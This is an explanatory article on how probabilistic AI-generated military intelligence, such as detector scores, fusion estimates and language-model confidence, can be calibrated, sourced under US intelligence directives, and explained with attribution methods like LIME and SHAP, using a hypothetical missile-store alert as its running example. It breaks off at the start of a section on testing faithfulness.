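# Explaining and Auditing AI-Generated Military Intelligence When the Origin of the Data Is Unknown

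## What a probabilistic intelligence product is and what a reader needs to trace

Military intelligence is information about an adversary or an area of operations that analysts have collected, processed and interpreted for decision-makers. Decision-makers receive it as an intelligence product, which can be a finished report, an alert, or a target nomination (a proposal to strike a particular place or person). Image detectors, statistical models and language models now do part of this work. They return probabilities or fluent text, so the resulting product is probabilistic, meaning it is a judgment that may be wrong, with some indication of how likely it is to be right. The trace of a product is the chain from that judgment back to the reasoning and data that produced it.

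Take an invented alert: "Building 14 is probably a missile store." Software found the building in a satellite image, an analyst checked the result, and a commander now has the sentence on a screen and the means to strike. Before acting, the commander may want to know:

- How probable is "probably"?
- What in the image led the software to this result?
- When did the satellite take the image, and has anyone looked at the building since?
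- Do other sources agree, and did they reach that view without using the same image?
- What else could the building be?
- Which parts of the assessment did a person judge, and which did software produce?
- What examples did the software learn from, and do they resemble this place?

An analyst who had studied the building alone, without models, could answer most of these questions in conversation. When models are involved, the analyst knows some of the answers, others are in the software, the company that labelled the training images may have a few, and for some questions nobody kept the answer.

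### From sensor to decision

The production chain has five steps. In collection, satellites, drones, intercepts, informants and data vendors supply the raw data. A model turns the data into detections or estimates. An analyst interprets these, then writes or approves a report. Finally, a commander decides what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) described a similar chain for AI in national security and argued that developers neglect two of its stages, verifying and validating the model before use and monitoring it afterwards.

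Information loses detail each time it is passed on. A detector's numerical score becomes a coloured box on a map, the box becomes the words "missile store", the analyst adds "probably", and a summary cuts the analyst's reservations to fit on one line. To trace the product, a reader has to recover what each step removed, and how hard that is depends on the kind of system that processed the data.

An image detector takes a picture and returns locations, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. It learns to do this from pictures that people have labelled. The score depends only on the picture and this training, so a reader needs to trace it to the pixels and the training examples.

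A fusion model combines several sources into one estimate. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes such a system as four layers. Data sources are at the bottom, and above them are a layer that learns concepts from the incoming data, a layer that fuses these into an estimate of the present situation, and a layer that predicts what comes next. A reader has to trace the estimate back to every source and check whether the sources are independent, because the estimate depends on both. For example, if one building in ten of a given type holds missiles, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A detection in a satellite image that is five times as common at missile stores as at other buildings raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises them to 25 to 9, or about 74%. But if the second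 sign is a report whose author only looked at the same image, the odds should not be multiplied again, and the probability is still about 36%.

A language model drafts text from documents that an analyst supplies or a search tool retrieves. When it writes "likely", the word may not reflect any measured probability. Blasch and colleagues warned in 2019 that software for summarising many documents gave results that were hard to repeat, and that users should check the sources before relying on the results. Today's systems are far more advanced, but their summaries still need checking against the sources.

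A single alert can pass through all three. A detector flags the building, a fusion model raises the estimate, and a language model writes the sentence. The commander cannot tell from that sentence which of them was the source of the word "probably".

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers detections, rankings or recommendations to a human who decides. The best-known current example is the US military's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, distinguishes it from Maven, a Defense Department programme whose work includes automated target recognition. The Maven Smart System is a software platform that takes in the output of that target recognition as one feed among many. Its main software contractor is the data-integration company Palantir. *Pentagon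 formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, from the technology site 3DTested, puts the number of sources at more than 150, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence, but attributes that figure to Palantir's own public demonstrations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command already had the system in March 2026, when a memo from the deputy defense secretary set out plans to give it stable long-term funding.

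### What US standards require of human analysts

The commander's questions predate the software. Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, require analysts to answer many of them. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), governs how analysts reason and express uncertainty. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how they cite sources.

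Both directives grew out of intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in a 2004 law, that someone evaluate how well intelligence products express uncertainty. The first Directive 203 followed in 2007. Its current text dates from 2 January 2015, with later amendments on the office that hears analysts' complaints and on analysts' mandatory annual training. Directive 206 dates from 22 January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI's official list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both directives in April 2026.

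Directive 203 contains nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments;
3. keep intelligence information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. assess alternative explanations;
5. address what matters to the reader, and the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
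7. explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, or that it does not;
8. make judgments as accurate as the information allows;
9. use visual material where it helps.

Several of these standards apply to a model with little change. "Methods" in the first would include the detector. Under the third, an analyst who assumes that nobody has converted Building 14 since the satellite passed over has to state that assumption if the argument depends on it, and explain what follows if it is false. The seventh is harder to meet. When a judgment changes from "unlikely" one week to "likely" the next, the analyst has to show what new information or different reasoning caused the change, but a model's judgment may change because of a software update when nothing has changed on the ground.

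For the second standard ODNI fixes a scale of likelihood terms, phrases that each stand for a range of probability:

| Probability | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
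| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

So the "probably" in the alert means 55 to 80%, and a commander who acts on it accepts a 20 to 45% chance that the building is something else. The double-counted estimate described earlier would have moved the building from "unlikely" to "likely". No term covers complete certainty, and adjacent ranges share an end point, so a figure of exactly 80% fits two terms.

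It is unclear how often analysts use the scale. In an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, someone who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that a "tiny percentage" used the Directive 203 framework. The same writer complains that the scale forces analysts to make needlessly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points, which is an overstatement because "likely" alone spans 25 points. The "tiny percentage" is also one person's recollection, but if it is roughly right, a reader cannot assume that "likely" in a given report refers to the official range.

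Likelihood also differs from analytic confidence, which is how well founded a judgment is. A person who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is even. An analyst with one blurred, four-month-old image may judge that a site very likely stores missiles but have low confidence in that judgment. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the subject. It forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

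Engineers make the confusion worse by calling a detector's score its "confidence". A score of 0.83 is not analytic confidence, because it doesn't account for the age of the image or the reliability of the source. It is an 83% likelihood only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Blasch and colleagues proposed standard wording for machine output that follows the rule about separate sentences. The first sentence gives the probability of the result and the sources behind it, and the second gives a percentage of confidence in the judgment. The second percentage is a weak point, because Directive 203 has no numerical scale for confidence, and a reader who sees two percentages will be tempted to multiply or average them.

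Directive 206 requires the analyst to add a numbered note each time a judgment depends on a source. The note gives the source's originator, date and classification, with an identifier precise enough for a reader to retrieve the item. It should point to the most original source available. A source descriptor covers the source's age, completeness, possible bias and possible deception, because these affect its quality. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base, including which sources corroborate or contradict one another. If analysts followed these rules for Building 14, a reader could find out the date of the image and whether the second report is independent.

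The directive's sourcing rules do not apply to every product, and their limits matter for military use. The directive defines a disseminated analytic product as one created by the analytic part of an intelligence agency, reviewed or validated by the agency, and sent to readers outside it. Agencies then nominate the types of product that the rules will cover. An alert that a targeting staff generates and acts on within its own system would probably not be covered. Even when the rules apply, an agency in a crisis or a time-sensitive operation may send the assessment first and reissue it with full sourcing up to 30 days later, by which time the strike may be long over.

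ODNI has extended both directives towards AI. ICS 206-01, a supplementary standard dated 2 December 2024, covers the citation of public and commercial information, and Federal News Network reported that it includes instructions for citing classification models and generative AI. According to Pangea Research, a site for open-source practitioners, analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. This detail matters because the same model can give a different result with a different prompt, setting or training set. If a data vendor is not the original source, the citation should also include the data's creator and any changes to the data.

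Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), goes further by requiring agencies to keep data traceable between a system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. Where relevant, they must design their AI so that staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206, and those staff remain accountable for the resulting analysis. The directive does not define how much traceability is practicable, and it might be very little for a fusion model with 150 feeds or a language model whose developer has not published its training data.

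### The reasoning half and the data half

The answers to the commander's questions make up the two halves of the trace. The reasoning half covers why the model gave this output, including which features of the image mattered, how much weight the second report carried, and what else the building could be. The data half covers where the data came from.

The data half covers both inputs and training data, which people easily confuse. The input here is the picture of Building 14, along with any reports that a fusion or language model took in with it. The training data consists of the earlier pictures or texts from which the model learned. Directive 206 was written for inputs, so a note citing the satellite image satisfies it even if nobody knows what the detector learned from. ODNI addresses training data separately in Directive 505, which orders minimum standards for documenting it. Blasch and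 colleagues had asked for similar documentation in 2019, including a record of how people chose and labelled the training data and which of it most affected a given prediction.

A reader may be able to trace the reasoning behind an assessment but not the origin of its data, or the reverse. Suppose an explanation tool correctly shows that the detector responded to a blast wall, a wide loading door and tracks from heavy vehicles, and an experienced analyst agrees that these are marks of a missile store. But the image is three years old, and the reseller who supplied it removed the capture date. The army has since moved the missiles out and a food distributor has moved in, so the assessment is false even though each step of the reasoning is sound.

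Now suppose instead that the analyst knows which satellite took the picture, at what minute, and who handled the file, and that the developer has documented every training image. The detector returns only 0.83. It may have responded to the loading door, or equally to the bare desert around the building, because most missile stores in the training set stood in desert. No one can tell which from these records, complete as they are, although someone could use them to check how many training images showed desert.

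An analyst who lacks the capture date can ask the supplier for it or request a new satellite pass. If the reasons for the score are missing, the analyst can use an explanation method or have someone examine the image without having seen the score.

### Who needs which explanation

How much of the trace a person needs depends on their job. Preece and Cerutti list six kinds of people who may want an explanation from an AI system: its creators, its operators, "executors" who make decisions based on its output, people affected by those decisions, people whose personal data trained it, and examiners such as auditors. They propose packing the same set of information with every output and letting each person unpack the part they need. The set has three layers. "Traceability" ties the explanation to the model's internal states, so that it is more than a story made up afterwards. "Justification" relates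 features of the input to the output in terms a person can follow. "Assurance" refers to the policies or concepts that give someone grounds to trust the system in general.

Preece and Cerutti's worked example is a public marketplace under camera surveillance. Software detects sudden violent movement. The system then adds sound from nearby microphones, which includes rhythmic chanting, and a person with local knowledge recognises a harmless ritual dance. The traceability layer would mark the movements that triggered the detection, and the justification layer would connect movement and sound to the conclusion. Assurance would show that the system had considered both a harmless and an aggressive interpretation, which is close to what the fourth standard of Directive 203 requires of a human analyst. The example is hypothetical, and Preece and Cerutti report no test of whether people make better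 decisions with such layers.

They also don't specify which layer suits which reader. For Building 14, the operator who watches the detector might need traceability most, with easy access to the highlighted pixels, because the operator can dismiss a detection that rests on a shadow. The commander, who has only minutes to deal with several alerts, might need a short justification, the likelihood, the confidence in a separate sentence, the age of the image and the main alternative. Highlighted pixels would be little use to a commander who has never trained in reading satellite images.

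An examiner who arrives months later must be able to reconstruct the information the operator and the commander had. This requires all three layers and also the data half of the trace, which no layer has to contain under Preece and Cerutti's definitions. Directive 206 helps with part of this by requiring the agency to keep a record, for at least a year, of sources that change or disappear, such as a web page or a chat session. It has no matching rule for the model. If the developer has since replaced the detector and kept no copy of the old version, the examiner can retrieve the image of Building 14 but cannot rerun it through the software that scored it.

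## How a model's score becomes a statement of likelihood

The detector gave Building 14 a score of 0.83, and the commander read "probably". To get from the score to that word, someone has to convert the score into a probability that holds for this area, combine it with other evidence and choose a likelihood term. An error at any of these steps can change the term the commander reads.

### From raw score to calibrated probability

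The last layer of the detector's network produces a raw number, z, with no upper or lower limit. A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), then converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so a raw number of 1.59 becomes 0.83. The score has the form of a probability, but no step so far ensures that it is accurate.

If the detector is calibrated, about 83 of every 100 buildings that score about 0.83 are missile stores, and the same match holds at every other score. Developers check this on held-out data, meaning labelled images that they kept out of training. They sort the detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that were correct. The usual summary of the differences is the expected calibration error (ECE):

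ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of detections, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that were correct, and conf_b their average score. Suppose there are 100 detections in two bins. Sixty have an average score of 0.90, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. The other forty have an average score of 0.60, and 22 of them (55%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the scores are off by 11 percentage points on average. They are too high in both bins, but you can't tell that from the ECE alone because it ignores the sign of the difference.

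A developer who finds that scores are too high can correct them by temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by a constant T. The developer chooses T so that the scores fit the held-out data. With T = 2, the score of Building 14 falls from 0.83 to 0.69. On the US scale it drops from "very likely" to "likely", although there is no new evidence about the building. An analyst who receives only the score cannot tell whether the developer made this correction, so the trace should record it.

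A low ECE does not make a detector useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system has an ECE of zero if it always gives a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, even though it then gives right and wrong answers the same score. The ECE also changes with the number of bins. For these reasons many researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a system can't get a very low Brier score without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

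### When the theatre differs from the test data

A detector can be well calibrated on its test images and badly wrong in the field, most simply because real sites are rarer there.

A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 90% of real missile stores and 5% of all other buildings. If it scans 10,000 buildings in a province, of which 100 are missile stores, it flags 90 of the stores and 495 of the other 9,900 buildings. Of these 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%, so on the US scale any one flagged building is "very unlikely" to be a missile store.

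The scan is still useful. It raises the probability that a flagged building is a real site from 1% to 15% and cuts the search from 10,000 buildings to 585, although it misses ten real sites. That justifies sending a drone for a closer look but not ordering a strike. A supplier could truthfully advertise the detector as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings correctly.

Now suppose the developer had tested it on 100 missile stores and 100 other buildings. It would have flagged 90 and 5, so 95% of the flags would have been right, and a developer who calibrated on these images would attach a probability of about 95% to a flag. The detector's error rates are the same in both places. Only the starting odds differ:

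odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

The ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1 in the test set, and from 1:99 to 18:99 in the province.

An analyst who knows how common missile stores are can therefore correct the figure, but an army that hides its missiles doesn't publish how many stores it has. A flag is right 8% of the time if the province has 50 sites and 27% of the time if it has 200. A report should give that range and the assumption of 50 to 200 sites behind it.

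The error rates can change as well. A detector trained on images of desert may have to handle forest, snow, a different camera angle or new camouflage. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 10%, the detector raises 990 false flags alongside the 100 real sites, and a flag is right only 8% of the time. Recalibration would need labelled images from the new area, which are scarce early in a conflict. Even in one place, a model's fit to the data tends to worsen over time. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, cites research in which machine-learning models degraded in 91% of cases as new data drifted away from the training data.

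### Counting one source twice

In the earlier example, two reports on Building 14 gave 74% if they were independent and 36% if they shared a source. Counting buildings gives the same figures and shows what to do when nobody knows whether the reports share a source.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings of this type are missile stores, so the prior probability is 10%. Any one report names half of the missile stores and a tenth of the other buildings. A missile store is thus five times as likely to be named as another building, and each report that names a building multiplies the odds that it is a missile store by 5.

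- **Independent reports.** Both reports name 25 missile stores (half of a half) and 9 other buildings (a tenth of a tenth of 900). Of these 34 buildings, 25 are missile stores, which is 74%.
- **One report copies the other.** Every building in one report is also in the other, so both name 50 missile stores and 90 other buildings. Of these 140, 50 are missile stores, which is 36%, the same as with a single report.

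If the provenance is unknown and the analyst thinks copying is as likely as not, pooling the two cases gives 75 missile stores among 174 buildings, or 43%. This is lower than 55%, the midpoint between the two cases' probabilities, because agreement is evidence of copying. Copied reports agree far more often than independent ones. The exact figure depends on how many buildings the reports name, but it will always be below the midpoint when copying is as likely as not.

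Software makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a satellite passes over the province again the next day and the detector flags the same building. If a fusion model treats the new flag as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 18 a second time, and the probability jumps from 15% to 77%. But if the shape of the roof caused a false alarm the first time, it would probably cause another, so the second flag adds almost nothing.

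The results can be placed on the US scale and on the British one, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out as the "Probability Yardstick":

| Case | Probability | US term | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag in the province | 15% | very unlikely | highly unlikely |
| Two reports, one source | 36% | unlikely | closest to "unlikely" |
| Two reports, even chance of copying | 43% | unlikely | realistic possibility |
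| Two independent reports | 74% | likely | likely or probable |

The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them. "Unlikely" ends at about 35% and "realistic possibility" starts at about 40%, so 36% falls between the two. At 43%, an American reader would see "unlikely" and a British reader "realistic possibility" for the same building. An analyst who passes an assessment to an ally should use the number, if it is still available, to choose the ally's term.

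### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

An analyst who drafts with a language model can ask it for a probability. The model generates an answer such as "80%" in the same way as the rest of the text, so the figure has a different origin from a detector's score. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. It is a position paper advocating a rival type of model built for numerical data, so its claim needs support from tests.

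Tests show that models' confidence figures are informative but tend to be too high, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, which is the difference between "very likely" and "likely". In one of the six tests, models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34%, while the true probability, based on US life tables, was about 10%. On the easiest questions, their confidence was too low. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, against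 0.15 for ordinary chat models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and says "25%" every time gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The study concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but this is weak as stated, since the two models in question have the same score to three decimals and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Its better evidence is the spread between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, scored 0.367.

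Fifty of the questions had answers that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. An analyst asking about a closed building is in a similar position. The models tended to give their answers to these questions a 25% chance of being correct, which is the chance of guessing correctly from four options, although they were right more often than that. This is encouraging, but a commander's question does not come with four options that include the correct answer.

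Smaller models are a particular concern because a unit that cannot send secrets to an outside service may want a model that runs on its own machines. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they were right or wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations that found that the prompt has large effects and that no single way of asking is best. A report that quotes a model's "80%" therefore needs to record the prompt as well as the model.

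A model's internal states may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal states, in a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match this internal signal reduced the calibration error. A developer could do this, but a customer who uses a commercial model through a remote service usually has no access to its internal states.

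The customer can still log the model's stated probabilities, compare them with outcomes and correct them, much as a developer does with a detector. But many intelligence questions take years to resolve or never do, and a correction learned from trivia questions or a past war may not apply to current intelligence questions. None of these studies tested models on intelligence reporting. Until someone tests the system in use on such reporting, an analyst should treat a model's "likely" as a draft and assign the likelihood term independently.

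### Words or numbers

Suppose the analyst has done all this and reached 74%. The report uses the word "likely", which the commander could take to mean anything from 55% to 80%.

The UK government defends expressing likelihood in words by arguing that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so readers would take "55%" as more precise than it is. This objection is weaker when a model has produced the number from counted errors, but it still applies to the 15% in the province, which depended on a guess about how many sites the enemy has. Giving a range addresses the objection better than using words does, because "between 8% and 27%" does not suggest a precise estimate and is still clearer than "very unlikely to unlikely".

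The main argument for numbers is that readers do not interpret the words as the scale defines them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public and asked what range of probability the writers meant. The answers overlapped with the official range by an average of 32% when the sentences used the words alone, and 66% when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the term, helped much less.

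The overlap measure is harsh. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65 to 70% has understood the term but scores only 20%, because the answer covers 5 of the 25 points in the official range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed the data and called the measure "unduly punitive", but they too concluded that intelligence organisations' current methods fail to get writers and readers to agree on what the terms mean.

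David Mandel also chaired SAS-114, a NATO research task group on how intelligence organisations assess and communicate uncertainty. Research in this field has found that words for likelihood also give implicit advice, which is a further problem with using them. "There is a small chance that the building is a clinic" directs attention to the clinic, while "it is unlikely that the building is a clinic" directs attention away from it, even if both writers have 15% in mind. A commander could act differently on the two sentences, and giving the number instead slants the message less.

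Defenders of verbal probability terms reply that the scales are at fault and can be repaired. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, including Mandel, 2017) notes that organisations had tested few of their scales on readers, and develops methods for setting the ranges from evidence about how people understand each term. The ranges in the British yardstick are similarly meant to match an average reader's understanding. This should reduce misreading, but a scale fitted to the average reader still misleads those who understand the terms very differently, and the commander may be one of them.

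Habit is another obstacle. A history published by the CIA quotes an official's comment on an earlier proposal for mostly quantitative methods. The official wrote that the US intelligence community had discussed the problem for more than ten years and that the results were "not thus far impressive". Changing the format does not guarantee better judgment either. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a paper from a US Department of Energy laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) cite a comparison of words with graphics in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words but inconsistent with every format. Dreslin and Baweja add that it is unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty that an AI model reports, and propose interviews to find out.

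On this evidence, a report should at least give the likelihood term with its range in brackets. If a model contributed a number, the analyst's file should keep that too. An agency that records "74%" can later check whether about three in four of those judgments came true, while one that records only "likely" can check only whether the share fell within a 25-point range.

### How British officials read AI-enriched intelligence

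Hughes and colleagues did their study for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. They interviewed 30 analysts and officials, individually or in groups, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials were given invented output from a machine-learning classifier and had to use it to respond to a threat to an election.

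The officials were more suspicious of the classifier than of other sources and examined its output much more closely than they usually would a piece of intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were willing to use it to start an investigation, but for a high-stakes decision they wanted corroboration from sources that a person could interpret. This demand is sensible provided the corroborating source is independent, because a human report whose author had seen the classifier's output would satisfy the officials without changing the odds that the classifier was right.

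Technical knowledge varied widely, and those who had it led the discussion. One of the others said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a report that anyone can understand, with technical details available on request, and a short expert briefing before important decisions.

They also describe how the analyst should condense the technical measures in stages. The analyst starts with error rates at various thresholds, the origin of the training data and other details about the model, then reduces these to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. The analyst combines those into a single rating of "statistical confidence" and uses it in choosing both the likelihood term and the separate statement of analytic confidence.

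A busy minister needs a summary like this, but this one has two weaknesses. First, "accuracy" could mean the 95% from the province, where 85% of the flags were wrong, so the analyst should use the share of flags that are right in the area concerned. Second, because the same rating affects both likelihood and confidence, a weak model could count against a judgment twice. An analyst might lower "likely" to "roughly even chance" because the model is unreliable, then mark the judgment as low confidence for the same reason, and the reader would discount it again. The analyst can prevent this by naming the weakness in the confidence statement and saying whether the likelihood term already allows for it.

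The 16 officials knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also covers only strategic decisions and leaves operational and tactical ones to future research. An official preparing for a National Security Council meeting can ask for a briefing on the classifier, but a commander with 585 flags on a map and a few minutes to act would have to rely on what the alert contains.

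## Explaining why a detector or classifier gave its output

An analyst may know what probability the detector's score of 0.83 corresponds to and still not know what in the image produced the score. It could have been the blast wall or the desert around the building. Feature attribution methods address this by dividing a model's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the reports that go into a fusion model. An attribution is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. An analyst can't reliably tell whether an attribution is faithful by how convincing it looks.

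### Heat maps from gradients

For images, the explanation is usually a heat map, an overlay that is brightest where the image most influenced the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter.

The gradient can miss a feature that mattered. Suppose the blast wall and the loading door have already pushed the score close to its maximum. A tiny change to the wall then barely moves the score, so the wall looks unimportant. Integrated Gradients corrects for this by starting from a reference image, often a black one, and turning it into the real image in small steps, adding up the gradients along the way:

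attribution of pixel i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(r + α(x − r)) / ∂x_i dα

Here S is the score, x the real image, r the reference image, and α runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the real image). The attributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores. But a pixel that is black in both images gets an attribution of zero, so the map cannot show that the detector relied on a dark shadow if the reference is black.

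Grad-CAM works with larger regions. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces "feature maps", each showing where some pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get one weight per map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. The averaging discards information about position. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025), a study of satellite images, cites a scene with five aircraft in which Grad-CAM marked only one. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the other four had no effect on the result.

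### LIME: imitating the model near one image

Gradients require access to the model's internals, which a customer may not have. The alternative is to change the input and record what happens to the output. The Occlusion method slides a blank patch across the image and notes how far the score falls at each position. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a more elaborate version called LIME:

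1. Software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. The model scores every copy.
4. Software fits a simple linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.
5. The patches with the largest positive weights become the explanation.

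The formula is a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one only for images close to this one. It may imitate badly if the real model behaves in a complicated way even for those images, but the software can measure the fit, and a report that uses LIME should state it. LIME also cannot show a reason that isn't tied to a particular part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Similarly, LIME could not show that a detector was responding to the colour cast of one satellite's camera.

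Their best-known experiment shows how such a method can expose a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. It is easy to recognise that snow is the wrong reason, but few people would know whether a particular texture of gravel indicates a missile store.

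### Shapley values: dividing the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each input. It then required that the base value and the numbers add up to the model's output, that an absent input get zero, and that an input's number not fall when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. Only Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, meet all three conditions. The paper's method, SHAP, is based on these values.

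The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the output when it joins:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, S is any subset of N without input i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

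A fusion model might use vehicle tracks and radio emissions to estimate the probability that a site holds a missile unit. Suppose it returns 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with tracks only, 0.20 with emissions only, and 0.80 with both.

| Order | Tracks add | Emissions add |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Emissions first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
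| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values sum to 0.70, the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Two inputs form only four groups to evaluate, but 20 form more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

Without the tracks, the model's output falls from 0.80 to 0.20. A commander who suspects that the tracks are fake and subtracts their Shapley value of 0.45 would get 0.35, which is too high. Tracks alone add 0.30 and emissions alone add 0.10. The other 0.30 arises only when both are present. The Shapley value splits it equally between them, but removing the tracks removes all of it. Anyone who doubts an input should rerun the model without it.

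The Shapley values also depend on what "without tracks" means, since most models need some value for every input. Software can replace the missing input with values drawn from all the reference data, or only from sites that match on the remaining inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of each other. Suppose tracks and emissions always occur together in the reference data. If the software uses only matching sites, knowing one input reveals the other, so both get equal credit instead of 0.45 and 0.25, although neither the model nor the site has changed. Pixels are far from independent, and *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this invalidates standard Shapley explanations of radar images. Its method compresses the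 image into a smaller set of features before calculating Shapley values.

Even a correct calculation does not show whether the inputs are true or whether they cause anything. If the enemy drove lorries up and down to make false tracks, the tracks would still get 0.45. Erasing the tracks with a bulldozer would lower the model's estimate, but the missiles would still be there. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be read as causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. This limits the methods' use in intelligence work, where the first guideline Baber, McCormick and Apperley give in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* is that explanations should include relevant causes.

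### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

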